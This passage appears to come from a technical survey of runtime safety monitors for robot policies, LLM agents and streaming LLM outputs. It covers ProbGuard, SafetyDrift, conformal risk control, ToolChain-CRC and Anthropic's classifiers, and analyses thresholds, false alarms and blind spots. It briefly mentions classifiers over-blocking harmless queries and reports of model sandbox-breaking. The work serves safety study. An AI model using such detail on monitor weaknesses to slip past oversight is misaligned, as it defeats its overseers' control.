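The 0.972 also comes from a favourable test. The runs used to fit and evaluate the probe shared the same tasks, starting positions and random seed, so the probe may have matched test runs to ones it was fitted on. Park and colleagues' results on new tasks are better evidence that OpenVLA's activations contain information about failure that carries over to other tasks.

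The failure times are also doubtful. For some runs, the software recorded a failure after the robot had made almost no progress for 25 steps. The 15 steps before that moment all fall within the stall, so a probe that identifies them is detecting a failure already under way. For failed runs with no recorded event, the failure time was set to the time limit, so a probe could score well by detecting that the run had gone on for a long time.

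### Calibrating on steps or on whole runs

Mahato and Ren set the warning threshold at the 95th percentile of all step scores from runs with a clear image, so about 5% of those steps exceed it however good the probe is. A warning began after two consecutive steps above the threshold and lasted three steps, followed by a five-step pause. The best probe gave 3.32 warnings per run, active for 2.63% of the steps. These figures imply an average run of about 380 steps, of which about 19 exceeded the threshold.

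Requiring two high steps in a row helped less than it might seem, because neighbouring steps are similar, so their scores tend to be high together. If the 19 steps were scattered at random, two would be adjacent about once per run. The actual rate was more than three times that.

Calibrating on whole runs would directly limit the share of successful runs that give a warning. For each successful run, the engineer would find the highest level that the score exceeded on two consecutive steps, then rank these values to set the threshold. With 57 successful runs and a 5% limit, the threshold would be the 56th smallest value. At most 5% of new successful runs would then give any warning, provided they were exchangeable with the old ones.

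The higher threshold would also catch fewer failures. Mahato and Ren did not measure how many fewer, but FIPER's results suggest that the drop can be large. When an alarm required both detectors, replacing the step quantile with the run maximum reduced false alarms from 35% to 13% of successful runs and the share of failures caught from 91% to 59%.

Some of the 3.32 warnings per run may have been correct, because 43% of runs with a clear image also failed. The study does not separate warnings in successful runs from those in failed ones, so its false-alarm rate is unknown. The count also comes from the same runs used to set the threshold. During each warning, the software replaced the robot's action with a dummy one, which may have changed how those runs ended.

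Mahato and Ren also tried acting on the warnings in runs with the black rectangle. With dummy actions, the best probe gave about ten warnings per run and a lead time of 182 steps. That lead time is weak evidence that the probe could predict failures that far ahead, because it had learned to recognise the last 20 steps before a failure, and random warnings at the same rate would often come long before the end of a run.

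In another version, the first warning ended the run, which happened in 91% of runs. Without the monitor, 17 of 100 runs from the same starting positions had succeeded and 83 had failed. If the outcomes would otherwise have been the same, at least eight of the 91 stopped runs would have succeeded.

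## LLM agents: intervening on the predicted probability of a violation

An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model chooses an action, carries it out through software tools or a robot's controls, reads the result and chooses again. ProbGuard, the monitor from the boiling-pot example, reduces the agent's situation to a few yes/no facts, so an engineer can calculate the risk score by hand. Wang and colleagues first posted the ProbGuard paper in August 2025, and the current version dates from 2026.

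### How ProbGuard computes its score

1. An engineer describes the danger with yes/no predicates. For the stove, these are whether it is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether the robot has been away for ten minutes or more. Each combination of answers is a state, and the engineer rules out impossible combinations and transitions.
2. The agent carries out the task many times (30 in the tests) without a monitor. Software counts how often each state follows each other state and turns the counts into probabilities. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the present one.
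3. Smoothing adds one to the count of every possible transition. Without it, a dangerous transition that happened not to occur in 30 runs would have a probability of zero.
4. A program called PRISM computes, for every state, the probability that the agent will never reach an unsafe state.
5. During a new run, the monitor identifies the current state and looks up this probability. It intervenes if the probability of staying safe is below the threshold θ, so a higher θ is stricter.

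For household tasks, the lookup takes less than 50 milliseconds with up to 32 states, which is short compared with the time an LLM needs to choose an action.

### A stove example with four states

Suppose the robot is "cooking" when the stove is on and it is in the kitchen, and "away" when it has left for less than ten minutes. The run ends as "finished" when the stove is off and the task is over, or as "unsafe" when the robot has been away for ten minutes with the stove on. In 30 invented runs, all starting in the cooking state, 29 finish and one becomes unsafe:

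| Transition | Count | Count plus one | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking → finished | 29 | 30 | 0.60 |
| Cooking → away | 9 | 10 | 0.20 |
| Cooking → cooking | 9 | 10 | 0.20 |
| Away → cooking | 8 | 9 | 0.45 |
| Away → away | 8 | 9 | 0.45 |
| Away → unsafe | 1 | 2 | 0.10 |

Let c be the probability of staying safe from the cooking state and a the probability from the away state. Each equals the average of the probabilities at the next step, where "finished" counts as 1 and "unsafe" as 0:

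- c = 0.60 + 0.20a + 0.20c
- a = 0.45c + 0.45a

The second equation gives a = 9c/11. Substituting this into the first gives c = 33/35, or 94%, and a = 27/35, or 77%.

With θ = 0.9, the monitor intervenes as soon as the robot leaves the kitchen, but with θ = 0.7 it does nothing until the ten minutes are up, which is too late. Every threshold between 0.78 and 0.94 gives the same behaviour, because the score takes no values in between.

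Without smoothing, c would be 29/30, the share of past runs that ended safely, and a would be 86%. So at θ = 0.8, whether the monitor calls the robot back depends on smoothing.

The example also shows a weakness of the Markov assumption. A robot that left one minute ago and a robot that left nine minutes ago are both in the away state, so both score 77%, although the second is much closer to a violation. An extra predicate, such as "away for more than five minutes", would distinguish them, but it would also add states, leaving less data for each state from the same 30 runs.

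### Driving tests

Wang and colleagues tested ProbGuard in a simulator on Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system. Apollo combines neural networks with hand-written rules and does not use an LLM. The tests therefore show that the method can monitor other kinds of controller, but not how well it predicts an LLM's choices.

Of the four safety rules, one forbids collisions and the other three have deadlines. For example, when a yellow light and a stop line are ahead, the car must stop within 100 control cycles. ProbGuard adds a countdown to the state so it can distinguish a car with 80 cycles left from one with 5 left.

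The comparison was with an earlier monitor for Apollo. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *REDriver*, measure how far the car's planned path is from breaking a rule and adjust the path when a violation is likely. REDriver's threshold σ is the margin at which it reacts, so a higher σ is stricter. The table gives the average lead time in seconds for each scenario, with 0 meaning no advance warning:

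| Scenario and rule | ProbGuard, θ = 0.3 | θ = 0.5 | θ = 0.7 | REDriver, σ = 0.4 | σ = 0.8 | σ = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Yellow light | 15.84 | 15.84 | 15.84 | 0 | 0 | 15.84 |
| 2. Red light | 13.41 | 13.41 | 13.41 | 0 | 0 | 3.30 |
| 3. No collision | 0.34 | 1.76 | 23.87 | 0.38 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| 4. Red light | 0.01 | 0.01 | 15.15 | 0 | 0 | 3.53 |
| 5. Red light | 6.22 | 9.33 | 21.06 | 4.08 | 5.04 | 8.04 |
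| 6. No collision | 12.57 | 23.02 | 38.66 | 0.58 | 1.18 | 1.71 |
| 7. Traffic jam | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.21 | 0.77 | 0.77 |

On safe runs, ProbGuard's false-alarm rate was 0% at θ = 0.3, 75% at 0.5 and 100% at 0.7. The longest warning, 38.66 seconds, came from a setting at which the monitor also fired on every safe run.

The seven lead times at θ = 0.3, the only setting without false alarms, ranged from 0.01 to 15.84 seconds, and three were under a second. A car braking at 0.92 g slows by about 7 mph in 0.34 seconds. ProbGuard takes about 0.1 seconds per check, so on a real car the 0.01-second warning would arrive after the violation.

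The 0% false-alarm rate is also uncertain. The safe runs came from six scenarios, but Wang and colleagues do not say how many runs there were. With 24 runs, for instance, zero false alarms would still be compatible with a true rate of nearly 12%.

### Why the threshold sometimes makes no difference

In scenarios 1, 2 and 7, all three thresholds gave the same lead time. As in the stove example, the score can change only when the car enters a new state. If the score drops from above 0.7 to below 0.3 in one step, all three thresholds trigger at the same time.

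Scenario 3, a left turn, is the opposite case. A slow-moving car with no priority vehicle or pedestrian ahead has an estimated collision risk of 47.15%, so its probability of staying safe is about 53%. With a priority vehicle ahead, the risk rises to 56.78% and the probability of staying safe falls to about 43%. A threshold of 0.7 triggers an intervention in both states, 0.5 only in the second, and 0.3 in neither.

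Scenarios 2, 4 and 5 use the same red-light rule, but only scenario 2 is insensitive to θ, so the type of rule does not determine which pattern occurs. An engineer has to list the scores of the states in each scenario to know which thresholds differ in effect.

### What the comparison with REDriver shows

Wang and colleagues argue that a probability is easier to interpret than REDriver's margin, which mixes units. Suppose a car is 2 km/h below a speed limit and 1 metre beyond the minimum gap. If the monitor uses the smaller number, the gap sets the margin at 1. If the gap is measured in centimetres, its value becomes 100, and the speed sets the margin at 2 instead. A single threshold of 1.2 therefore has no consistent meaning across such rules.

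The lead times support ProbGuard less clearly. At θ = 0.3, it warned earlier than REDriver at σ = 1.2 in two scenarios, later in three and at the same time in two. ProbGuard warned much earlier at θ = 0.7, but at that setting it also fired on every safe run. Wang and colleagues give no false-alarm rate for REDriver, so the table cannot show which monitor warns earlier at the same false-alarm rate.

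### Household tests: stopping and re-prompting

The tests with an LLM used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to control a simulated household robot. ProbGuard learned a chain from 30 runs of each task. When a score was low, it either stopped the run or re-prompted the model by adding a warning to the model's instructions. The warning gave the rule at risk, the current state and the transition that made a violation likely. The model could then choose another action, such as turning off the stove before leaving.

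| Response | θ | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Re-prompt | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

Stopping at θ = 0.9 removed 94% of the unsafe runs, but also 82% of the completed tasks. The paper gives no false-alarm rate for these tests, but the table allows an estimate. Without a monitor, the unsafe and completed shares add up to 100%, apart from rounding, which suggests that every run was either unsafe or completed, but never both. If so, and if the monitor changed nothing in the runs it let through, it must have halted every run that was neither unsafe nor completed.

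At θ = 0.9, the monitor halted 87% of runs. Unsafe runs fell by 38 percentage points, so about 44% of the halted runs would have been unsafe. Halting runs at random would have given 41%. The same arithmetic for the other thresholds gives:

| θ | Runs halted | Share of halted runs that would have been unsafe | Completed tasks lost per extra violation averted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 22% | 52% | 0.9 |
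| 0.5 | 38% | 51% | 1.0 |
| 0.7 | 74% | 48% | 1.3 |
| 0.9 | 87% | 44% | 3.8 |

The last column compares each setting with the next laxer one, except in the first row, where the comparison is with no monitor. Raising θ from 0.7 to 0.9 is worthwhile only if a violation does more harm than losing 3.8 completed tasks, which may be true of a house fire but not of a broken plate.

These ratios are low because violations were common. If only 1% of runs would have been unsafe, a monitor with the detection and false-alarm rates estimated for θ = 0.9 would lose about 87 completed tasks for each violation averted.

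The initial score probably explains much of the over-stopping. In the stove example, the unsmoothed initial score equals the share of past runs that ended safely. If 41% of a task's past runs were unsafe, its score starts near 0.59, and a monitor with θ = 0.7 or 0.9 halts the agent before it has done anything. A threshold this high mainly determines which tasks the agent may attempt.

The score may also have overestimated the safety of the runs it let through. If the scores were accurate, at most 10% of the runs that never fell below 0.9 should have become unsafe. Under the same assumption, the actual share was 20% (2.60% out of 13.02%). These percentages fit a total of 192 runs, which would make this 5 runs out of 25, so the difference could be due to chance.

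*Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) provides more direct evidence of how false alarms affect task completion. It tests filters that detect malicious instructions rather than forecast violations, but blocking a safe task has a similar effect in either case. Without a filter, an agent completed 61.87% of safe tasks. With a filter that wrongly flagged 26.76% of them, it completed 45.15%. Giving the filter camera images as well reduced false alarms to 18.12% and raised completion to 50.67%. Both completion rates are almost exactly what would result if every false alarm made the agent fail the task.

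### Why re-prompting preserves more tasks

An agent that is re-prompted after a false alarm can still finish its task, unlike one that is stopped. At θ = 0.9, agents completed 47.74% of tasks with re-prompting, compared with 10.42% with stopping. Re-prompting also led to fewer unsafe runs and more completed tasks than stopping at θ = 0.5. Compared with no monitor, it lost only about 0.4 completed tasks for each violation averted.

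After a correct alarm, re-prompting protects less well than stopping, because the model may ignore the warning or choose another dangerous action. Unsafe runs were more than five times as common with re-prompting as with stopping at the same threshold. About 38% of re-prompted runs were neither unsafe nor completed, so the warnings also led some agents to abandon or fail tasks. Wang and colleagues did not test a graded response, such as re-prompting at a high θ and stopping at a lower one.

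ProbGuard used 12% fewer tokens (the units of text that an LLM processes) than AgentSpec, an earlier monitor that checks hand-written rules after each action. It used fewer because it rejected unsafe plans earlier. The household results do not include AgentSpec's rate of unsafe runs, so they do not show which monitor is safer.

### How far to trust a chain learned from 30 runs

Given enough runs, ProbGuard guarantees with 95% confidence that its estimate of the probability of staying safe is within 10 percentage points of the true value. For the probability that the monitor uses, this requires between 185 and 1,016 runs. A stronger guarantee that covers a wider range of properties requires from 530 to about 100,000 runs in the household tests. Wang and colleagues used only 30 runs, to see whether a small sample was useful in practice, so neither guarantee applies to their results.

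The stove example shows how much one run can matter. If none of the 30 runs had become unsafe, the score in the away state would be 88% instead of 77%. If two had, it would be 66%. With a threshold of 0.7, the robot would be called back only at 66%.

The guarantee also assumes that the Markov chain is the right kind of model. If the chain treats one minute away and nine minutes away as the same state, more runs would not correct the error.

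ProbGuard learns the chain before deployment and does not update it. If the owner replaces the LLM, or starts interrupting the robot more often, the old probabilities may no longer apply. The monitor's own warnings can also make them inaccurate. A robot that has just received a warning is probably more likely to return to the kitchen than the unmonitored robots in the 30 runs, but its score in the away state stays at 77%. The monitor may therefore keep repeating a warning that the robot is already following.

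### Forecasting data leaks by type of task

*SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) applies a similar chain to office work. An agent may read customer records, save a summary and email it outside the company, and the sequence can leak data even if each step looks routine. The monitor tracks the most sensitive data the agent has seen, the most powerful tool it has used and whether its actions can be undone. Fixed rules convert these into one of five risk levels, from safe to violated.

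The stove example has a safe end state, "finished", but this chain has none, so every agent in it eventually commits a violation. Dhodapkar and Pishori therefore compute the probability of a violation within a limited number of steps. The monitor intervenes when this probability exceeds a threshold, so here a higher threshold is less strict.

The Markov assumption did not hold when tested. Knowing the previous state as well as the present one raised the accuracy of next-state predictions from 75.3% to 81.6%. But a monitor that used both states had the same detection and false-alarm rates as one that used only the present state.

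Leaving out the type of task caused a larger error. In a single chain for all tasks, an agent at the "mild" level had a 46% chance of a violation within five steps, compared with 30% at the "critical" level. The order was wrong because mild states occurred mostly in communication tasks, where violations were common. Using separate chains for four types of task corrected the order.

On 72 test runs by Claude Sonnet, an Anthropic model, the monitor compared with other methods as follows:

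| Method | Violations detected | False alarms on safe runs |
|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift monitor | 94.7% | 11.8% |
| LLM judging each step alone | 52.6% | 38.2% |
| LLM judging each step with the last three actions | 57.9% | 47.1% |
| Keyword rules | 44.7% | 55.9% |

The monitor warned an average of 3.7 steps ahead. It raised false alarms in 4 of 34 safe runs (12%, with a 95% interval of 5% to 27%).

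The type of task could account for almost all of this accuracy. Of the study's 357 runs, all 100 communication runs and 80 of the 100 data-handling runs ended in a violation, compared with 6 of the 157 runs on system administration and debugging. A monitor that flagged every communication and data-handling run, without watching the agent, would catch 180 of the 186 violations (96.8%) and raise false alarms on 20 of the 171 safe runs (11.7%). The study does not show that following the agent's steps improves on this rule, except in choosing a later moment to intervene.

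The labels may also hide false alarms, because the software records a violation when an agent sends an email irreversibly after reading sensitive data, even if the agent removed the sensitive parts first. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that this may inflate the violation rate for communication tasks.

### Forecasts written by language models

A Markov chain needs predicates chosen in advance for each kind of task. Other monitors use a language model as a world model, which describes in words an action's likely consequences. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) uses such forecasts to make an agent revise its action or its whole plan when the predicted risk exceeds a threshold.

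*JANUS* (Xiong, Hao and colleagues, 2026) trains one model both to summarise what is likely to happen next and to judge whether the run is safe. Averaged over four benchmarks, harmful or manipulated tasks succeeded 7.1% of the time with this monitor and 39.7% without one. On one benchmark's harmless tasks, the agent scored 0.680 with and without the monitor. This is encouraging, but the matching scores don't measure the false-alarm rate, because some interventions may have helped the agent and offset others that stopped it.

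Forecasting where a run is heading appears to help the monitor avoid false alarms. When Xiong and colleagues made the trained model judge runs without first writing a forecast, the score on harmless tasks fell to 0.557, and the success rate of attacks on the same benchmark rose from 5.4% to 7.8%.

General-purpose LLMs tend to intervene too soon. *PASTABench* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 of them on 1,139 simulated runs, which they watched step by step. On average, the models interrupted 46.61% of runs before the first sign of danger and only 0.44% too late. The best model, GPT-4o, interrupted at a suitable moment and correctly identified the risk in 40.74% of runs. Every run contained a hazard, so the 46.61% is not a false-alarm rate, but a model that interrupts before anything suspicious has happened would probably interrupt many safe runs too.

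*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a lightweight monitor that sets its thresholds from safe runs instead of relying on an LLM's judgement. It uses conformal calibration for two scores, one for immediate danger and one for risk that builds up over the run. The monitor acted before the first hazardous step in 96.3% of unsafe long runs, and each check took 25 milliseconds on average. In a separate live test, the safety rate was 72.92% and task utility stayed at 90.38% of its original level.

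Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, compared forecasts that an agent could consult with a gate that blocked risky actions and asked for a revision. In office-style digital tasks, optional forecasts changed the safety score by between −3.4 and +2.6 points out of 100, depending on the model. The gate had a larger effect:

| Agent's model | Digital safety score, without → with gate | Digital completion score | Household tasks completed safely |
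|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 85.1 | 83.6 → 82.4 | 23.0% → 22.4% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69.5 → 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 | 20.4% → 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 74.5 | 85.7 → 77.3 | 28.3% → 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 89.8 → 85.2 | 27.5% → 26.0% |

The gate made all four agents safer in the digital tasks, but only one safer in the household tasks. It used about six times as many tokens in the digital tasks and three times as many in the household tasks. In separate tests of the forecasts, several models missed many more risks beyond the first step. Their overall accuracy could stay high despite these misses because most steps were safe.

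Zhao and colleagues then altered the forecasts that Qwen3.5-27B received in the digital tasks. Replacing the forecasts with irrelevant text raised the safety score by 3.5 points compared with the normal gate and lowered completion by 10.5 points. Reversing their content raised the safety score to 90.1, mainly because the agent did very little, and the completion score fell to 13.7.

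## Stopping a language model's output before it is complete

An LLM writes its reply one token at a time, so a monitor can read the unfinished text and cut it off before the user sees the rest. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, study a simple monitor that uses a second model, the verifier. The verifier reads the prompt and the reply so far and estimates the probability that the output is safe, which can mean harmless or, for a maths solution, correct. The monitor raises an alarm the first time this estimate falls below a threshold λ, so a higher λ makes it stricter. ProbGuard uses the same kind of rule, but it looks up the probability for a state that an engineer has defined instead of estimating it directly from the text.

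Suppose the verifier scores the five steps of a solution 0.95, 0.90, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.85. With a threshold of λ = 0.6, the monitor stops the model at the third step, even though the later scores would have been above the threshold, while with λ = 0.5 it lets the model finish. Only the lowest score determines whether the alarm goes off, so engineers need to calibrate λ on complete outputs, just as they calibrate robot monitors on whole runs. The alarm can stop the model, call a stronger verifier or ask a person to review the output.

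### Conformal risk control

Calibration requires past outputs labelled safe or unsafe. Schirmer and colleagues set the threshold λ by conformal risk control, which limits the average of a chosen loss. For yes/no errors, this gives the same threshold as split conformal calibration. It also works for graded losses, such as a severity between 0 and 1, as long as a stricter threshold never increases the loss.

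A miss is an unsafe output whose score never falls below λ. To limit the miss rate to ε, the engineer takes n unsafe outputs and chooses the lowest λ for which

(misses + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ ε

With 50 unsafe outputs and a limit of 10%, the rule permits four misses, because four misses give 5/51, or 9.8%, and five would give 6/51, or 11.8%. The engineer finds the lowest score in each of the 50 outputs and sets λ just above the fifth highest of these scores.

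If a new unsafe output is exchangeable with the old ones, the monitor misses it with probability 5/51, by the same ranking argument as in split conformal calibration.

With eight unsafe outputs, the left side of the rule is at least 1/9, or 11.1%, even if the monitor misses none of them. So no threshold satisfies the rule at a 10% limit with fewer than nine unsafe examples. The engineer would have to collect more unsafe examples, accept a looser limit or halt every output.

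### The high-probability version

The 10% limit applies to the average miss rate over all the calibration sets the engineer might have drawn, but a deployed monitor uses just one. A threshold set to miss four of 50 unsafe calibration outputs has a 43% chance of missing more than 10% of new unsafe outputs.

A stricter version limits that chance. For each possible λ, the engineer computes an upper confidence bound on the true miss rate, then picks the lowest λ whose bound is within the limit. With 90% confidence and the same 50 examples, the monitor may miss only one, and the minimum number of unsafe examples needed rises from 9 to 22. Allowing fewer misses requires a higher λ, which causes more false alarms. Schirmer and colleagues suggest this version when a single violation is serious and there is enough calibration data.

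### Limiting false alarms or misses

To limit false alarms, the engineer applies the same formula to safe outputs and picks the highest λ that satisfies it. This value is the upper bound on λ, while a limit on misses sets the lower bound.

If the ceiling is 0.45 and the floor is 0.30, any threshold between them meets both limits on the calibration data. If the floor is instead 0.60, no threshold meets both, and the engineer has to relax one of the limits or find a verifier that better separates safe from unsafe outputs.

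Both limits also depend on new outputs being exchangeable with the calibration data. That is doubtful when some users try to get harmful text, because they may change their requests after the monitor stops them.

### Tests on maths and harmful replies

Schirmer and colleagues tested three kinds of output, mainly with a limit on false alarms:

| Data | What the monitor scored | Verifier | Share of unsafe outputs flagged |
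|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, a set of maths problems | Each step of a solution | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, trained to score reasoning steps | Above 90% for one model, near a 30% false-alarm limit |
| FineHarm, single replies to users | Each token | Qwen2.5-1.5B, fine-tuned on FineHarm's training data | Close to 100% |
| Anthropic's red-teaming data, in which people tried to elicit harmful replies | Each reply in a conversation | Llama Guard, a general safety filter | Below 80% |

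Statisticians call the share in the last column the monitor's power. The verifier with the near-perfect result on FineHarm was trained on the same kind of data as the test, so the result may not carry over to other traffic.

The maths solutions came from Claude Haiku 4.5, which solved 90% of the problems, and Mistral-7B-Instruct, which solved 26%. OpenAI's o3-mini labelled each solution by comparing its final answer with the correct one. Users of the same monitor would see a much larger share of false alarms with Claude, because fewer of its solutions are wrong. Over 1,000 problems, a monitor that flags 80% of wrong solutions and 10% of correct ones would raise 80 correct alarms and 90 false ones for Claude, compared with 592 and 26 for Mistral.

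When Schirmer and colleagues limited misses instead, a strict limit led to many false alarms, more with Claude than with Mistral. They connect this difference with Claude's larger share of correct solutions, which cannot explain it by itself because the false-alarm rate is already a percentage of correct solutions. A stronger model's mistakes may be harder for the verifier to distinguish from correct work.

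### One threshold against a sequential test

The competing monitor, e-valuator, uses the whole history of scores. At each step, a classifier estimates how many times more probable that history is in an unsafe output than in a safe one. One version raises the alarm when this ratio reaches 1/δ, the threshold for an e-process. The other sets its threshold using another set of safe outputs, which usually makes it less cautious.

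The false-alarm limits held except on Mistral's solutions, where the 1/δ version exceeded the limits of 5% and 10%. Its guarantee requires the true probability ratio, which the classifiers only estimate. The 1/δ version also caught the most wrong solutions at strict limits, but part of this advantage came from the extra false alarms.

The single threshold flagged wrong maths solutions about halfway through, on average. The sequential tests caught more of them but flagged them much later. On the red-teaming data, the second version of e-valuator caught more of the harmful conversations than any other method. On FineHarm, the single threshold caught more of the harmful replies than any other method. The single threshold raised its flags earlier on both datasets.

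These delays slightly favour the single threshold, because each average covers only the outputs that the monitor flagged. A monitor that also catches difficult cases near the end has a longer average delay, even if it is just as quick on the easy ones. Like FIPER's alarm times, the delays do not give the lead time. Stopping halfway can keep the user from reading a wrong answer at the end of a maths solution, but it may be too late for a harmful reply if the dangerous part came first.

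Running a verifier requires a second model to process the text at every step. Using the probabilities that the writing model assigns to its own tokens takes almost no extra computation. Schirmer and colleagues scored each step by its least probable token. On Mistral's solutions, near a false-alarm limit of 30%, the verifier reached a power above 0.9, while the token probabilities reached about 0.5. A score unrelated to correctness would reach about 0.3, so the token probabilities contain some information about correctness, but much less than the verifier's scores.

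### When retrieval or tools change after calibration

Many LLM systems retrieve documents or call software tools before answering. If the document index becomes outdated or a tool starts returning errors, the model may answer just as confidently from worse evidence. A verifier that reads only the answer may give the same score even though the risk has risen.

Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *ToolChain-CRC*, therefore score the whole run. Each retrieval, tool call and final answer gets a risk score S from 0 to 1, and the run's score is

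1 − (1 − S₁)(1 − S₂) … (1 − S_T)

Steps scored 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1 give the run a score of 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.35. The system accepts the run if its score is no higher than a threshold, so a higher threshold is laxer. Otherwise it retrieves again, calls a safer tool, declines to answer or asks a person. Adding a step can never lower the score, so the system can intervene as soon as a run exceeds the threshold. Long runs also exceed it more easily. Ten steps scored 0.05 each give 0.40.

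Conformal risk control then picks the highest threshold at which accepted failures stay within a target, usually 8% of all runs. The steps within a run may depend on one another, but whole runs must be exchangeable. Drift breaks that condition, so ToolChain-CRC gives more weight to the calibration runs most like the current ones. Its guarantee then depends on the assumption that risk changes at most in proportion to the measured distance between the reweighted runs and the current ones. If the features used to measure distance do not reflect a new tool fault, the distance stays small while the risk rises.

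The guarantee also needs an allowance for sampling error of √(ln(m/δ)/(2n)), where m is the number of candidate thresholds and n is the effective number of calibration runs after weighting. In the most realistic test, n averaged about 321. With 50 candidate thresholds and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the allowance would be 10.4 percentage points, which is more than the 8% target, so the theorem could not support any threshold. In a separate check of the drift calculation, the combined allowance for drift and sampling error was typically 67.5 points. Opoku and Banahene present this figure as a warning that the calibration data no longer fit, and do not claim it certifies the risk.

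ToolChain-CRC also applies the 1/δ rule to evidence that accumulates during a run. The limit on false alarms holds if the expected risk at each step stays within the target. With a target of 8%, a fair bet can multiply the evidence by at most 12.5 per step. For a false-alarm limit of 1%, the evidence must reach 100 before the alarm goes off, so a single bad retrieval cannot trigger it. The proof also requires the actual risk at each step, but during a run the system has only its own risk scores. If those scores are too low, the alarm may never go off.

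The tests made retrieval and tools less reliable after calibration. The table gives the share of all runs that the system accepted and that then counted as failures:

| Test | Scoring only the answer | Scoring the whole run | Whole run with drift correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated chain of tools | 10.4% | 1.3% | 0.6% |
| Simulated retrieval and tool use | 10.4% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| Retrieval from a public set of passages | 31.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
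| Question answering with a check on sources | 12.2% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Working agent with retrieval and a counting tool | 35.5% | 22.9% | 5.5% |

Scoring the whole run accounts for most of the improvement, and the drift correction made a large difference only in the last test. The answer-only method is at a disadvantage because a run counts as a failure if any step fails, even if the answer looks acceptable. None of the tests used a commercial LLM. Even the working agent relied on fixed programs to choose and run its tools, so the results are better evidence for the statistical method than for how an LLM agent would behave.

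The percentages are shares of all runs, so they can make the accepted runs look safer than they were. In the last test, the system intervened in 86.4% of runs and accepted 13.6%. Accepted failures were 5.5% of all runs, which met the 8% target, but about 40% of the accepted runs failed. When the system scored only the answer, it accepted 43.6% of runs, and 81% of those failed.

The high intervention rate came from stopping failures, not from false alarms. Subtracting the failures from the accepted runs leaves 8.1% of all runs under either method, so both accepted the same number of successful runs, and the extra interventions removed failures. Failures were very common because retrieval failed in 91.4% of the tasks. An operator who wants most accepted answers to be sound would need to limit the share of failures among those answers directly.

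### Anthropic's deployed classifiers

Anthropic screens conversations with Claude for dangerous content, such as help with making chemical or biological weapons. According to *Exstill* (2026), its first system used one classifier to check the user's input and another to score the reply token by token, and halted the reply when the score crossed a threshold. The second system runs a low-compute probe of Claude's internal activations on every exchange. If the probe flags an exchange, a stronger classifier checks the request and the reply together.

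Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives these figures for the two systems:

| | First system | Second system |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals of harmless queries | 0.38 percentage points more than without it | 0.05% |
| Extra computing | 23.7% | About 1% |

The 0.05% comes from a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, and the 1% is an estimate for Claude Opus 4.0 traffic. Anthropic reports an 87% drop in refusals, but the baseline is uncertain because Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the rise in refusals under the first system was not statistically significant.

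The system saves compute by using the strong classifier rarely. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that the final system uses a fortieth as much compute as one that checks every exchange with a full classifier. If the second stage uses about as much compute per exchange as that classifier, it can check no more than about one exchange in 40. The probe can be allowed many false alarms because a flag leads only to a second check. But the stronger classifier never checks a harmful exchange that the probe misses.

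A rate of 0.05% means 500 refusals per million harmless queries. This is an average, and rates differ widely between subjects. In tests of the first system, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported false-positive rates of 1.50% on one set of chemistry questions and 26.05% on a harder set. Larger classifiers generally produced fewer false positives at the same level of protection.

Anthropic also tested for misses. In 198,000 attempts to defeat the second system, testers found one high-risk vulnerability. This is encouraging, but it does not measure the share of harmful requests that get through in ordinary use.

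For Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic chose a much stricter setting. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a wide "safety margin" of probably harmless cybersecurity requests that the classifiers block to miss fewer dangerous ones. The company also blocked almost all biology queries at launch because it considered the possible harm catastrophic. In the cost rule, a very large L likewise justifies intervening at a low probability of harm. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered the safeguards.

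When a classifier blocks a request to Fable, a less capable Claude model answers instead, so a false alarm harms the user less than a refusal would. In independent results on agent tasks, reported in *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself, and the pass rate was 17.6% on those diverted to Claude Opus 4.8. The diverted tasks may have been harder, so the switch may not explain the whole difference.

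In August, Anthropic rewrote the biology classifier's rules to exempt more harmless uses and retrained it. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), this cut biology-related switches by about 85%. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2, released in November, had about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 in early testing. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. Without miss rates for both versions, outsiders cannot tell how much of the reduction came from better classifiers and how much from a laxer threshold.

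Since June, Anthropic has also had Claude assess many conversations immediately after replying. This check flags conversations for review but cannot block anything. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* gives the check's false-positive rate on Fable 5 as 1%, which is 20 times the refusal rate of the second streaming system. Anthropic can tolerate the higher rate because a false alarm does not interrupt the user. The check found 78% of the conversations that a more expensive classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones.
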